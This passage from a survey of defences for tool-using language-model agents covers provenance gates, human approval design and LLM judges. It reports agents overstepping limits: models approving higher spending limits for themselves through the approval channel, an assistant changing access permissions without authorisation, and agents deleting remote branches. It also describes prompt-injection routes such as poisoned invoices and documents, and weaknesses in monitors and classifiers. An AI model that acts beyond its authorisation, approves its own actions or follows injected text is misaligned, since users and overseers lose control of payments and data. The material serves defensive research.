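4. **Exact-match check.** Before each committed call, code confirms that the call fits its schema, that no placeholder remains, and that every authority-bearing argument exactly equals a value in the request. The first refusal stops all the remaining writing calls.

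Let q be the user's request and G(q) the set of values in it. G(q) contains the e-mail addresses, bank account numbers, web addresses, dates, quoted strings and numbers in q, as well as every phrase of up to eight tokens. A call may run only if each of its authority-bearing arguments is in G(q) or the user has confirmed that argument. The match has to be exact, so a request that mentions 100 euros doesn't permit a payment of 1 euro.

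The committed calls and the exact-match check protect against different attacks. In tests on eight of the models, no attacks succeeded with both in place. Without the exact-match check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the Planner could add writing calls after reading, 53 succeeded, because an attacker can sometimes reach a goal using only values the user mentioned.

The main test attacked all 15 models on AgentDojo:

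| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

A separate program audited the logs of 25,452 CapLite episodes, across all models and attacks. It recomputed the permitted values and found no call that broke the rules. This result is expected because the code compares every authority-bearing argument with the request, so the audit mainly shows that the software works as designed.

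CapLite's guarantee has gaps that don't show up in the attack count of zero. Hostile text can still change a date, the wording of a message or the agent's final answer to the user. The researchers excluded one AgentDojo goal from that count, which only requires adding a sentence to the final answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against it.

More seriously, CapLite completes less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. Weak planning by small models explains much of this. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the committed calls were wrong or missing. Another 8 to 12% involved requests for user confirmation, which always went unanswered in the test.

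### Accepting the sources a user names

People often make requests without stating the values needed to carry them out. One AgentDyn task is to download a document that Lily has shared by e-mail, summarise it, and send the summary back to her. Her address isn't in the request, so CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm it. Ma and colleagues designed ROPE to accept the address from Lily's e-mail because the user named her as a source.

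ROPE treats three kinds of text as trusted. The first is the user's request and account identity. The second is content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an e-mail whose sender the mail system has verified. The third is the user's own protected records, such as a log of completed orders. ROPE treats everything else the agent reads as text an attacker could have written.

Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the request and a table of sensitive arguments, each with a default rule. It can replace a default with another rule that suits the task better. The main rules are:

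| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Those in the request or the user's account identity |
| Sourced | The same, plus those from a source the user named |
| Record | Those in the request, the account identity or the user's protected records |
| Constant | One value that the router fixes from the request |
| Explicit | None, unless the router fixes the target (the default for actions such as deleting a code repository) |
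| Free | Any value, for text that the user leaves to the agent |

The router never receives the results of tool calls, so hostile text in them can't affect the rules. During the task, ordinary code records where each text came from, using the platform's data about senders and records. Before a sensitive call runs, the code checks whether each value appears whole in an accepted text, so "evil.com" doesn't pass just because a trusted text contains "notevil.com". The rules stay fixed, but the set of accepted texts grows as the agent reads, so the agent can find Lily's address halfway through the task and use it.

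On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent using ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With no defence, it completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also replaced the router with fixed policies. When every sensitive value had to come from the request, completion fell to 18.3%. When any value the agent had encountered was acceptable, completion was 35.0%, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that task-specific rules recover much of the useful work that a uniform rule blocks.

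The router has to be capable, though. The main results used Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened two default rules across AgentDyn's 60 tasks. Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8%. Ignoring every loosened rule brought attack success back to zero for all the routers tested, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the three cheaper routers. Some of ROPE's designers also worked on AgentDyn and on AutoDojo, the source of the adaptive attacks in their tests, so an independent test would be valuable.

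ROPE also relies on the platform's records of who sent what. A fraudster who only writes under a supplier's name fails the check because the verified address is different, but one who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox passes. If the user has asked the assistant to follow the bank details in that supplier's e-mail, ROPE would accept the account ending in 99.

### One value for one field

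CXI, whose schema comparison appeared earlier, controls where each value may be used. Santos-Grueiro calls its central mechanism a typed release. A model may suggest a value that it found in untrusted text, but the suggestion gives the value no authority. Trusted code has to convert the value to canonical form, check it against reliable records, and issue a release for one named field.

For example, the log of an automated software test may show which file caused a failure. If that file exists in the project, a release can allow its path in the file_path argument of an editing tool. The release applies only to that field, and the log still can't be used to select the tool or fill in the approval_state field. The agent may also quote the log in a comment, but the quoted text remains untrusted. If another agent later reads the comment, its gate must treat the text as untrusted too.

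CXI permits text that an attacker could have written to influence a protected field only through a typed release that names that field. The rule covers influence as well as copying, so if a sentence in the log caused the model to choose a tool, CXI treats the choice as coming from the log, even if the tool's name came from the company's own list.

The call itself needs permission too, because correct arguments don't justify paying the same invoice twice. CXI requires a permit that covers the particular action and has a limited number of uses. A ledger marks the permit as used before the tool runs. In a small set of 20 attacks, CXI rejected all 20, while a simplified check on the sources of arguments rejected 12. The attacks that the simplified check missed included calls that shouldn't have happened at all.

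Santos-Grueiro tested the full system on 400 episodes in which live models worked on code repositories. With CXI, 231 ended in a safe and correct result, and no unauthorised argument, effect or call reached a tool. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change had no authorisation, and 35 because an authorised change ran but didn't solve the task. The gate's refusals therefore account for at most 61 failures, or about 15% of all episodes. In another 720 episodes on AgentDojo tasks, CXI authorised 204 actions, again with no observed violations.

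These results depend on people classifying every field correctly. The policies for 24 tools and similar endpoints covered 149 fields, 85 of them protected. The first audit produced 18 findings, including fields that could change a program's behaviour but that nobody had marked as dangerous. A repeat audit listed nine high-severity and nine medium-severity findings, but no final blockers for these policies. A company that writes its own policies will probably make similar mistakes.

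### The account ending in 99

The designs treat the fraudulent invoice differently because they accept values from different sources. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay V-101's invoice INV-004512 for 2,400 euros without specifying an account. The assistant can find one account in the vendor register and another in the e-mail.

| Design | Accepted sources for the account | Registered account, ending in 11 | Account in the e-mail, ending in 99 |
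|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, with a policy that names the register | The user or the register | Pays | Refuses |
| CapLite | The user's request | Asks the user to confirm | Asks the user to confirm |
| ROPE, with the record rule | The request or the register | Pays | Refuses |
| CXI, with no release from e-mails to the account field | Trusted records | Pays | Refuses |

The account ending in 99 comes only from the e-mail, so no design pays it automatically. CapLite treats every tool result as untrusted, including data from the register, so it also stops the legitimate payment until the user confirms the account. A company using CapLite would do better to remove the account argument from pay_invoice and let the payment service look up the account.

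With CXI, the e-mail can still supply one argument without influencing where the money goes. If the user asks the assistant to pay whatever invoice V-101 has just sent, trusted code could take the invoice number from the e-mail, check that the invoice is open and belongs to V-101, and release the number to the invoice_id field.

A provenance check is only as reliable as the source it relies on. Ma and colleagues prove that ROPE's records stay reliable during a task if every tool that writes to a record applies rules at least as strict as those for the calls that later use that record. The vendor register needs the same protection.

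### When only the document has the value

Sometimes a legitimate value appears only in a document that an attacker could have written. In one AgentDyn task, a user asks an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it, and explains that the payment instructions are in the bill. The agent finds the bill, reads the account number and tries to pay 1,810. There is no attack, but ROPE blocks the payment because the account number appears only in the bill.

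A check on origin can't solve this, because a legitimate account number and a planted one would both come from the bill. This problem is a common reason for refusals. In the tests without attacks, 96 failed tasks contained a call that ROPE had denied, and in 83 of them the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written. In the tests with attacks, seven attacks succeeded because the user had left the value of a sensitive argument to be determined entirely by such text.

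*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) allows untrusted text to fill in the details of a task the user has authorised, but not to expand what the agent is authorised to do. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent can take the file's identifier from the search results. It can't follow an instruction in those results to send a copy to someone else, because that would add a recipient the user didn't authorise. The paper's system, SARA, records text that suggests actions and requires each later call to be supported by the user's goal and earlier authorised steps. It kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63% in the paper's four main settings on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, although it relies partly on a model's judgement.

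The account number on the electricity bill completes a payment that the user requested, but it also determines who receives the money. The file identifier is less dangerous because Alice remains the recipient, although an attacker may still try to substitute a different file.

Xu and colleagues tried a looser rule for identifiers, which accepted a record if its name matched a phrase in the user's request. A name shows what a record is supposed to contain but not who created it, so attackers could plant a file or an invitation with a matching name, and 23 of 103 such attacks succeeded. The researchers left the rule out of CapLite, which stopped all 104 attacks in the corresponding test.

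The safest remedy is to get the value from a source other than the bill. The user could state the account number in the request, or the company could add the electricity supplier to its register before the agent handles any bills. Trusted code could also check the number against an independent record, such as a bank's service for matching names to accounts, before it issues a release. If no independent source exists, the software can refuse the payment or ask a person who can verify the number. Asking the user to confirm the digits shown in the bill adds little protection, because the user would be looking at the same document.

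### When a trusted source supplies the wrong value

Conversely, a value can come from a reliable record but not be the one the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check accepts the address because the directory is trusted, although the user never authorised that recipient. An outdated record or an old e-mail thread can cause this error without any attack.

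The accounts assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the user asks it to pay V-101, but an old thread leads it to call pay_invoice with supplier V-102 and the account that the register lists for V-102. The account matches the supplier in the call, so the two-line account check passes. Only comparing the call with the user's request would show that the money is going to the wrong company.

The system that Ameur and colleagues built, IntentFlow, adds this comparison. A model turns the request into a list of what the user authorised, such as the action, the recipients and the file paths. A hand-written directory translates phrases like "my manager" into addresses. An authority-bearing argument with value v is safe only if both conditions hold:

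safe(v) = (the request authorises v) ∧ (the source of v is acceptable)

In 50 test attacks, the wrong value came from trusted internal material. A check on provenance alone let all 50 run, while IntentFlow blocked them all. A simplified version of CaMeL's check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked all 50, but it blocked 16 of 50 legitimate tasks in which the user had referred to a person or a service by another name. IntentFlow translated those names and let all 50 legitimate tasks through.

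The test gave IntentFlow the correct list of authorised values instead of making a model infer it, so the result shows that the comparison works when the list is correct. In a separate check on 400 other tasks, a live model produced the lists and no decision changed, though the researchers caution that those tasks were not a demanding test of this step. The prototype also accepts any fragment of the request as authorised, so if the user had typed manager@company.com, the address ager@company.com would pass. ROPE's requirement that a value appear as a complete item, not as part of a longer one, would prevent this.

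Requests are often too vague for software to determine what they authorise. In another test, users referred to services by names that IntentFlow couldn't always match to an address. IntentFlow stopped all 30 attacks but carried out only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. When it could ask the user about the unclear cases, it carried out 28 and still stopped every attack. That result assumes the user always answers correctly.

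## When should a person approve an action, and what does the approval cover?

IntentFlow carried out far more legitimate requests when it could ask the user about unclear ones, but the user in that test always answered correctly. Real users are often busy, and they can only judge what the screen shows them. A developer who adds an approval step has to decide which calls justify interrupting the user and what each approval permits.

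### Which calls should go to a person?

OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, mostly those that are expensive or hard to undo. For example, a company may never recover a mistaken payment, whereas anyone can rewrite a poor draft.

Other calls need a person's approval because no fixed rule can capture what they mean for the user. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of deleting all the .tmp files in a project directory, which may or may not be safe depending on how the user works with those files. The prompt often omits this information, and then even a perfect model could not infer it.

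Asking a person to approve an action helps only if they know, or can find out, something the gate can't check. The finance director can check whether the company received the goods on a 7,500-euro invoice. The gate should refuse the payment to the account ending in 99, because the right response is to phone the supplier, and an "approve" button would make it easier for the director to skip the call.

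The simplest triggers depend on the severity of the call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes ASU, a gateway that asks for approval when a call has a new recipient, exceeds a set amount or destroys something. It also adds up a user's recent actions and, by default, asks again after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes. A cumulative limit like this would catch the ten payments of 4,900 euros that the company's per-call rules let through.

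Somebody has to label the tools by severity first, and automatic labelling is unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. A simulated rule meant to block a whole category missed 14% of the tools that belonged to it.

A gate can instead ask whenever the agent has read untrusted content that may have influenced the call. The two triggers often disagree:

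| Call | Severity trigger | Untrusted-content trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A 7,500-euro payment, before the agent has read any outside text | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| A deletion based on a misunderstood request from the user | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| An e-mail to an address that appears only on a web page | Asks only if new recipients count as severe | Asks |
| A calendar entry based on a customer's e-mail | Doesn't ask | Asks |

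Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code project. An approval trigger based on untrusted content would have missed this because no attacker was involved.

That trigger can also produce too many approval requests. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, a 2026 paper on agents that use signing keys, describes a system that refers requests with tainted contents to an operator. It warns that a flood of such requests can lead operators to approve without looking, and its prototype doesn't limit their number. The accounts assistant reads outsiders' invoices all day, so nearly every payment would trigger a request.

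Combining the two triggers is more practical. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for web-browsing agents, marks text from web pages and then scores the risk of the action. For the accounts assistant, severity is the better trigger for payments, since the vendor register already protects the account number. The untrusted-content trigger suits authority-bearing arguments with no register to check against, such as a new client's e-mail address. Little evidence compares the two triggers directly, so this division is based more on reasoning than on tests.

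### What a sound approval contains

Kodathala and colleagues require that a compromised agent be unable to produce an approval, and that each approval be tied to the exact action that runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which link a customer's authentication code to the amount and payee on the screen and void the code if either changes. Without this condition, an agent could get approval for a harmless call and then substitute another.

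Many current agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop, allow a call to change after it has been approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and could check for this in eight. Four of those eight allowed such changes.

The approver also has to see the actual call. According to *The Verifiable Action Card*, current confirmation messages combine labels from the web page with text from the model, and an attacker can influence both. Suppose an agent e-mails a report to the user's boss and blind-copies an attacker. The agent's description could mention only the boss. If trusted code writes the confirmation message from the call's arguments, the approver sees both recipients.

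The approval must also include the approver's identity, so that the gate can check whether this person may authorise this action. It needs an expiry because circumstances change. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. But they warn that asking for renewed approval too often leads users to choose "remember my approval", which removes the check. Finally, the approval should work only once.

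### Showing the consequence

Even the exact arguments may not reveal what is wrong with a call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to put the individual invoice lines in a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the approver has to know how the agent made the file.

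Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each person judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
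| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. It is less certain that stating the consequence helped. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the version that stated the consequence than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than an ordinary user would meet, and people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones with the best screen.

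The statement also depends on software that correctly tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and an approver would get no warning about the rest.

### An invoice for 7,500 euros

Suppose the user asks the accounts assistant to pay V-101's invoice INV-004730 for 7,500 euros. The account ends in 11 and matches the register, but the amount is above 5,000 euros, so the policy gate holds the call and sends an approval request to the finance director.

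The director's screen shows the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount, the full account number, and a note that the account matches the register. It also shows that the 5,000-euro limit triggered the request. Trusted code takes all of this from the call and the company's records. If the assistant's explanation is shown, it appears in a separate box marked as unverified. The director should also be able to open the invoice and the original order.

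If the director approves, the gate stores a record:

| Part of the record | In this case | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call | pay_invoice with INV-004730, V-101, 7,500 euros and the account ending in 11 | Use of the approval for a different payment |
| Digest | A short fingerprint computed from the whole call | A small change that nobody sees |
| Approver | The finance director, with the time of approval | Approval by someone without the authority |
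| Expiry | 30 minutes after approval | Payment after circumstances have changed |
| Status | Unused | A second payment on the same approval |

Before the payment runs, the gate checks the record against the call:

```
run the call only if
    digest(call) == approval.digest
    and now < approval.expires
    and approval.status == "unused"
    and the current rules still allow an approved payment
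```

Suppose the assistant then finds a late fee in an e-mail and changes the amount to 7,900 euros. The digest no longer matches, so the gate refuses the call, and the director has to receive a new request that shows 7,900 euros. Reducing the amount to 7,000 euros would also void the approval, because the director agreed to settle a particular invoice in full. ASU also runs its own stored copy of the approved call, so the agent cannot supply the arguments again.

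A digest detects only changes inside the call. If pay_invoice had no account argument and the payment service looked up the account in the register, someone could redirect the money by editing the register after the approval, without changing the call. The record should therefore include the account the director saw, and the gate should compare it with the account the service is about to use.

The payment service may also time out, leaving the assistant unable to tell whether the money has gone. In *Agenra*, an approval stays used even if the tool fails, so a retry needs a new approval. This prevents an automatic second payment, but a director who receives the same request again may approve it and pay the invoice twice. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a design that handles this problem for access requests. If the system has saved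 a request but its response times out, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

The company can do the same for payments if the gate sends the approval's identifier to the payment service as a unique reference. A retry with that reference returns the result of the first attempt. If the service doesn't support such references, the gate should check the payment's status before it requests the director's approval again.

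### Keeping the agent out of the approval channel

None of this protects the company if the assistant can approve its own payment. An agent could answer a "reply yes to continue" message in a chat it can write to, or read an approval code from an inbox it can open. E-mailed codes would be a particularly bad choice for the accounts assistant, because its job is to read the company's e-mail. Agents use such openings even without an attacker. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that nine of ten models with access to the approval channel approved a higher spending limit for themselves at least once.

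A passkey can close this gap. It consists of a secret key on the user's device and a matching public key that the service holds. To approve an action, the user unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs a challenge from the service. If the challenge contains the digest of the call, the signature covers only that call. The agent can't produce the signature without the secret key, and an auditor can verify it with the public key. A one-time code, by contrast, isn't tied to a call, and anyone who obtains it can use it.

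However, the device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the director relies on a web page to show the right payment. The page has to come from a server that the agent can't alter. The agent also must not be able to register the first passkey in the director's name, because it could then approve everything itself.

In simulated trials by Kodathala and colleagues, a separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. But the trials didn't include an attacker who controlled that computer's display, the case where a separate device should help most.

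### A request for dashboard access

An article in Biometric Update by product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. During a test, someone mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request, though nobody had told it to.

Vuppala uses a hypothetical employee, Emily, to show how to prevent this. Emily asks the assistant for permission to view a client's usage dashboard. The process separates her confirmation from the decision to grant access:

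1. Emily's login establishes who she is, and a policy check confirms that she works on this client and may request access.
2. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
3. A designated approver decides on the request.
4. A separate provisioning service reads the approved details from the record and ignores anything the assistant writes. It checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, and then makes the change.
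5. The assistant checks whether Emily's own account can now open the dashboard before it tells her so.

While she waits, Emily tells the assistant that the owner is out and asks it to just give her access. If the assistant tries, the application blocks the attempt, because the assistant's connection can only check permissions and the provisioning service holds the credential for changing them. Emily's "yes" covered one request and did not authorize the assistant to decide on it.

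Vuppala recommends testing the refusal with the same login and urgency as the normal case, so that the missing approval is the only difference. The article describes a practitioner's design and gives no failure rates. Its separation of roles would also suit the accounts assistant, with the clerk who asks for a 7,500-euro payment confirming what to submit and the finance director deciding whether to pay.

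### How carefully do people check?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before most commands and file changes. In March 2026, the company reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though they may have rejected many of them for poor quality. A high acceptance rate for commands is reasonable if most commands are harmless.

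In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its own replacement for manual approval. Even so, the setting alone can't easily explain why so few testers refused such a clear danger.

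Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These figures are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest.

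Vague requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

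Setting rules in advance worked less well than reviewing each action in Yan's study of 113 people outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and its block rate was about 20 percentage points lower after adjustment. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left the difficult decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

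### Responsibility or habit?

Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved but concede that constant requests turn users into "OK-button machines". They argue that only the user knows what the user wants, and that a model guessing at it can be wrong or fall for an attack. They also found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval during a task, and treat this as evidence that human approval is more reliable than the automated alternatives. But adoption is weak evidence of protection, since an approval button is also easy to build and shifts some of the blame to the user.

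Approval makes a named person responsible. In Vuppala's example, if an agent used a shared administrator account, nobody could tell afterwards who wanted the access or who agreed to it. A record with the director's name solves this problem, and the director may be more careful knowing it exists. But if the payment was the sixtieth request of the afternoon, the record proves only that the director pressed a button, so the company has someone to blame but almost no added protection.

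Anthropic responded to the fatigue by reducing the number of approval requests. In October 2025, it reported that a sandbox had cut them by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely within set boundaries. In March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which a model-based classifier decides whether to allow most risky actions, and in August this became the default for individual and team plans. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers or staff depend on.

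A company can reduce approval requests without using a classifier by settling routine cases with written rules, such as the 5,000-euro limit. It should also limit how many requests an agent can send, because a misled agent might repeat one until someone approves it. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Kodathala and colleagues could check for such a limit in seven runtimes, and none had one within a run.

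Designers should be cautious about letting software learn new rules from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so software that switches to "always allow" after the tenth click could grant a permanent permission because someone stopped paying attention. ASU's narrower option lets the approver permit similar calls for a limited time and number of uses. The amount may vary up to a cap, but the recipient and account stay fixed. This saves a director some work, but a single careless click can approve several payments.

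## Can a second language model act as the policy gate?

If people stop reading approval requests carefully, a second language model can make some of the decisions for them, as the classifier in Claude Code now does. Developers refer to such a model as a judge. It receives a call the agent has proposed and returns allow or deny.

A second language model used as a judge is outside the acting model, and a gateway can send it every call. But hostile text in its input may influence its verdict, and nobody can inspect a language model as fully as Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor.

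The NCSC therefore prefers checks without a language model, and *NOMOS* follows the same principle. Its code uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages to decide whether to allow each call, so a misled agent's claim that "the user has approved this transfer" has no effect.

The argument for adding a judge is that some rules are hard to express in code. A rule against disclosing unreleased financial results is a good example, because software has to recognise those results in whatever wording the agent uses. Google Cloud recommends its judge for policies "too complex to hard-code", such as verifying approvals before an agent submits an invoice. That is a weaker example, because ordinary code can check a stored approval record.

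### Google's rules in plain language

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, let an administrator write rules in ordinary English. A language model interprets the rules afresh for every tool call, so the system doesn't translate them into a policy language such as Cedar. The model uses the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the proposed call to check whether the call complies with the rules and matches what the user asked for. The call must pass both checks, unless an administrator has switched off the second.

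Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send e-mail and delete drafts. Its one rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses before the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester’s seniority". The judge allows an e-mail to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor because it breaks the rule. When hidden text in a planning document leads the agent to try to delete a folder of forecasts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

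Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns in the same article that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. Sehrawat advises companies to start in a dry run mode, which logs verdicts without blocking anything, and to keep their other controls. The judge also needs the relevant facts, so if a rule depends on the earnings date, the administrator has to put that date in the agent's instructions.

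The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a provider sends piece by piece while the model is still writing. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed call may return an error or no verdict, so a company has to make sure its agents don't use streaming. In a sample log entry on the same page, the verdict on one refund took 1,859 tokens. That is a lot of computation for some of Google's suggested rules, such as accepting refunds only up to 80 dollars. Code can compare two numbers with almost no computation and always gets the same answer.

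### What should the judge be allowed to read?

A judge that reads everything the agent has read is exposed to the same hostile text. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which Parker announced in December 2025, avoids this by receiving only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content. The critic is a separate Gemini model that checks each action the browser's planning model proposes and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and can try again, or return control to the user if it keeps failing.

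This isolation protects the critic from a hostile product review that has misled the planning model. To succeed, the attacker must get the planning model to propose an action that the critic will approve without having received the review. The protection is incomplete because a misled planning model may also influence the description of the action. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic "directly".

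The isolation also hides information that the critic may need. Suppose a user asked the accounts assistant to pay supplier V-101, and a similar critic checked the assistant's calls. The critic could veto a payment to V-102 because the request names V-101, whereas the account check would miss the error. But if the assistant tried to pay V-101 at the account ending in 99, the critic could not check the account number, because the request doesn't include one and the critic has seen neither the e-mail nor the register.

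Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Code. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, which may contain hostile text. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. So if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, including tool results and explanations made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

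Google treats the critic as one of several layers. Chrome for Developers (2026) classifies critics as probabilistic and recommends combining them with fixed limits on the sites an agent may use. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, lists the critic alongside site restrictions and human approval, and writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an error rate for the critic.

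### How often do judges get it wrong?

Anthropic publishes error rates for a system that combines fixed rules with a classifier. The rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project, and the classifier checks all other calls in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. The classifier then reasons at length about the calls that the filter flagged.

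| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Overeager actions go beyond what the user authorised, with no attacker involved. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a shared project's history.

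A judge model can still do better than a tired person. Hightower (2026) reports that in the August test, only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command, while the classifier caught 89%. But Hightower maintains that "The classifier is not a policy". If a company's written controls require a developer to approve each action, replacing that approval with the classifier removes the control, however accurate the classifier is.

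In other studies, judge models grade finished work, which is easier than deciding on live calls but shows how well they apply written criteria. In *ShellBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human graders on 250 of 278 decisions. The graders confirmed 81 of its 84 passes on safety criteria, but only 10 of its 17 fails. The judge in *PROBE* (2026) flagged 77% of 207 cases as policy violations. One critical policy required the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before changing anything, and every violation the judge reported under it was a false alarm. The researchers later scored that policy with ordinary code.

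Judges can also give different answers to the same question. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) points out that fixing the model version and reducing the randomness of its output doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. The paper recommends first running a judge as a separate advisory stage, with the fixed checks still in force, and comparing its verdicts with human labels.

The wording of a rule can also affect a model's verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of agents' behaviour against a safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the same prompt was rerun. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving an exception to the front of the policy. The judges did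 respond to changes in meaning, since a more lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction.

A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes after harmless rewording, but 31% of the changes it did show were on clear cases, where the verdict shouldn't change. A company that uses a stronger judge should therefore expect fewer unintended verdict changes when it edits a rule, but it can't work out in advance which decisions an edit will affect, as it could with Cedar and a solver.

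### ToolFence

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use fixed checks for most calls and a judge for calls that the rules don't cover. The system works in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, an isolated model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each one names a tool, the accepted sources for its important arguments and the number of times the agent may use it.
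2. When the agent proposes a call, a controller that contains no language model compares it with the list. The controller also checks the argument values, the stage of the task and the remaining uses. If everything matches, the call runs.
3. If the list has no permission for such a call, the judge decides whether to add one. In the published prompt, it receives the user's request, the tool and the required source of each argument, but not the argument values. Its instructions are to refuse when unsure.
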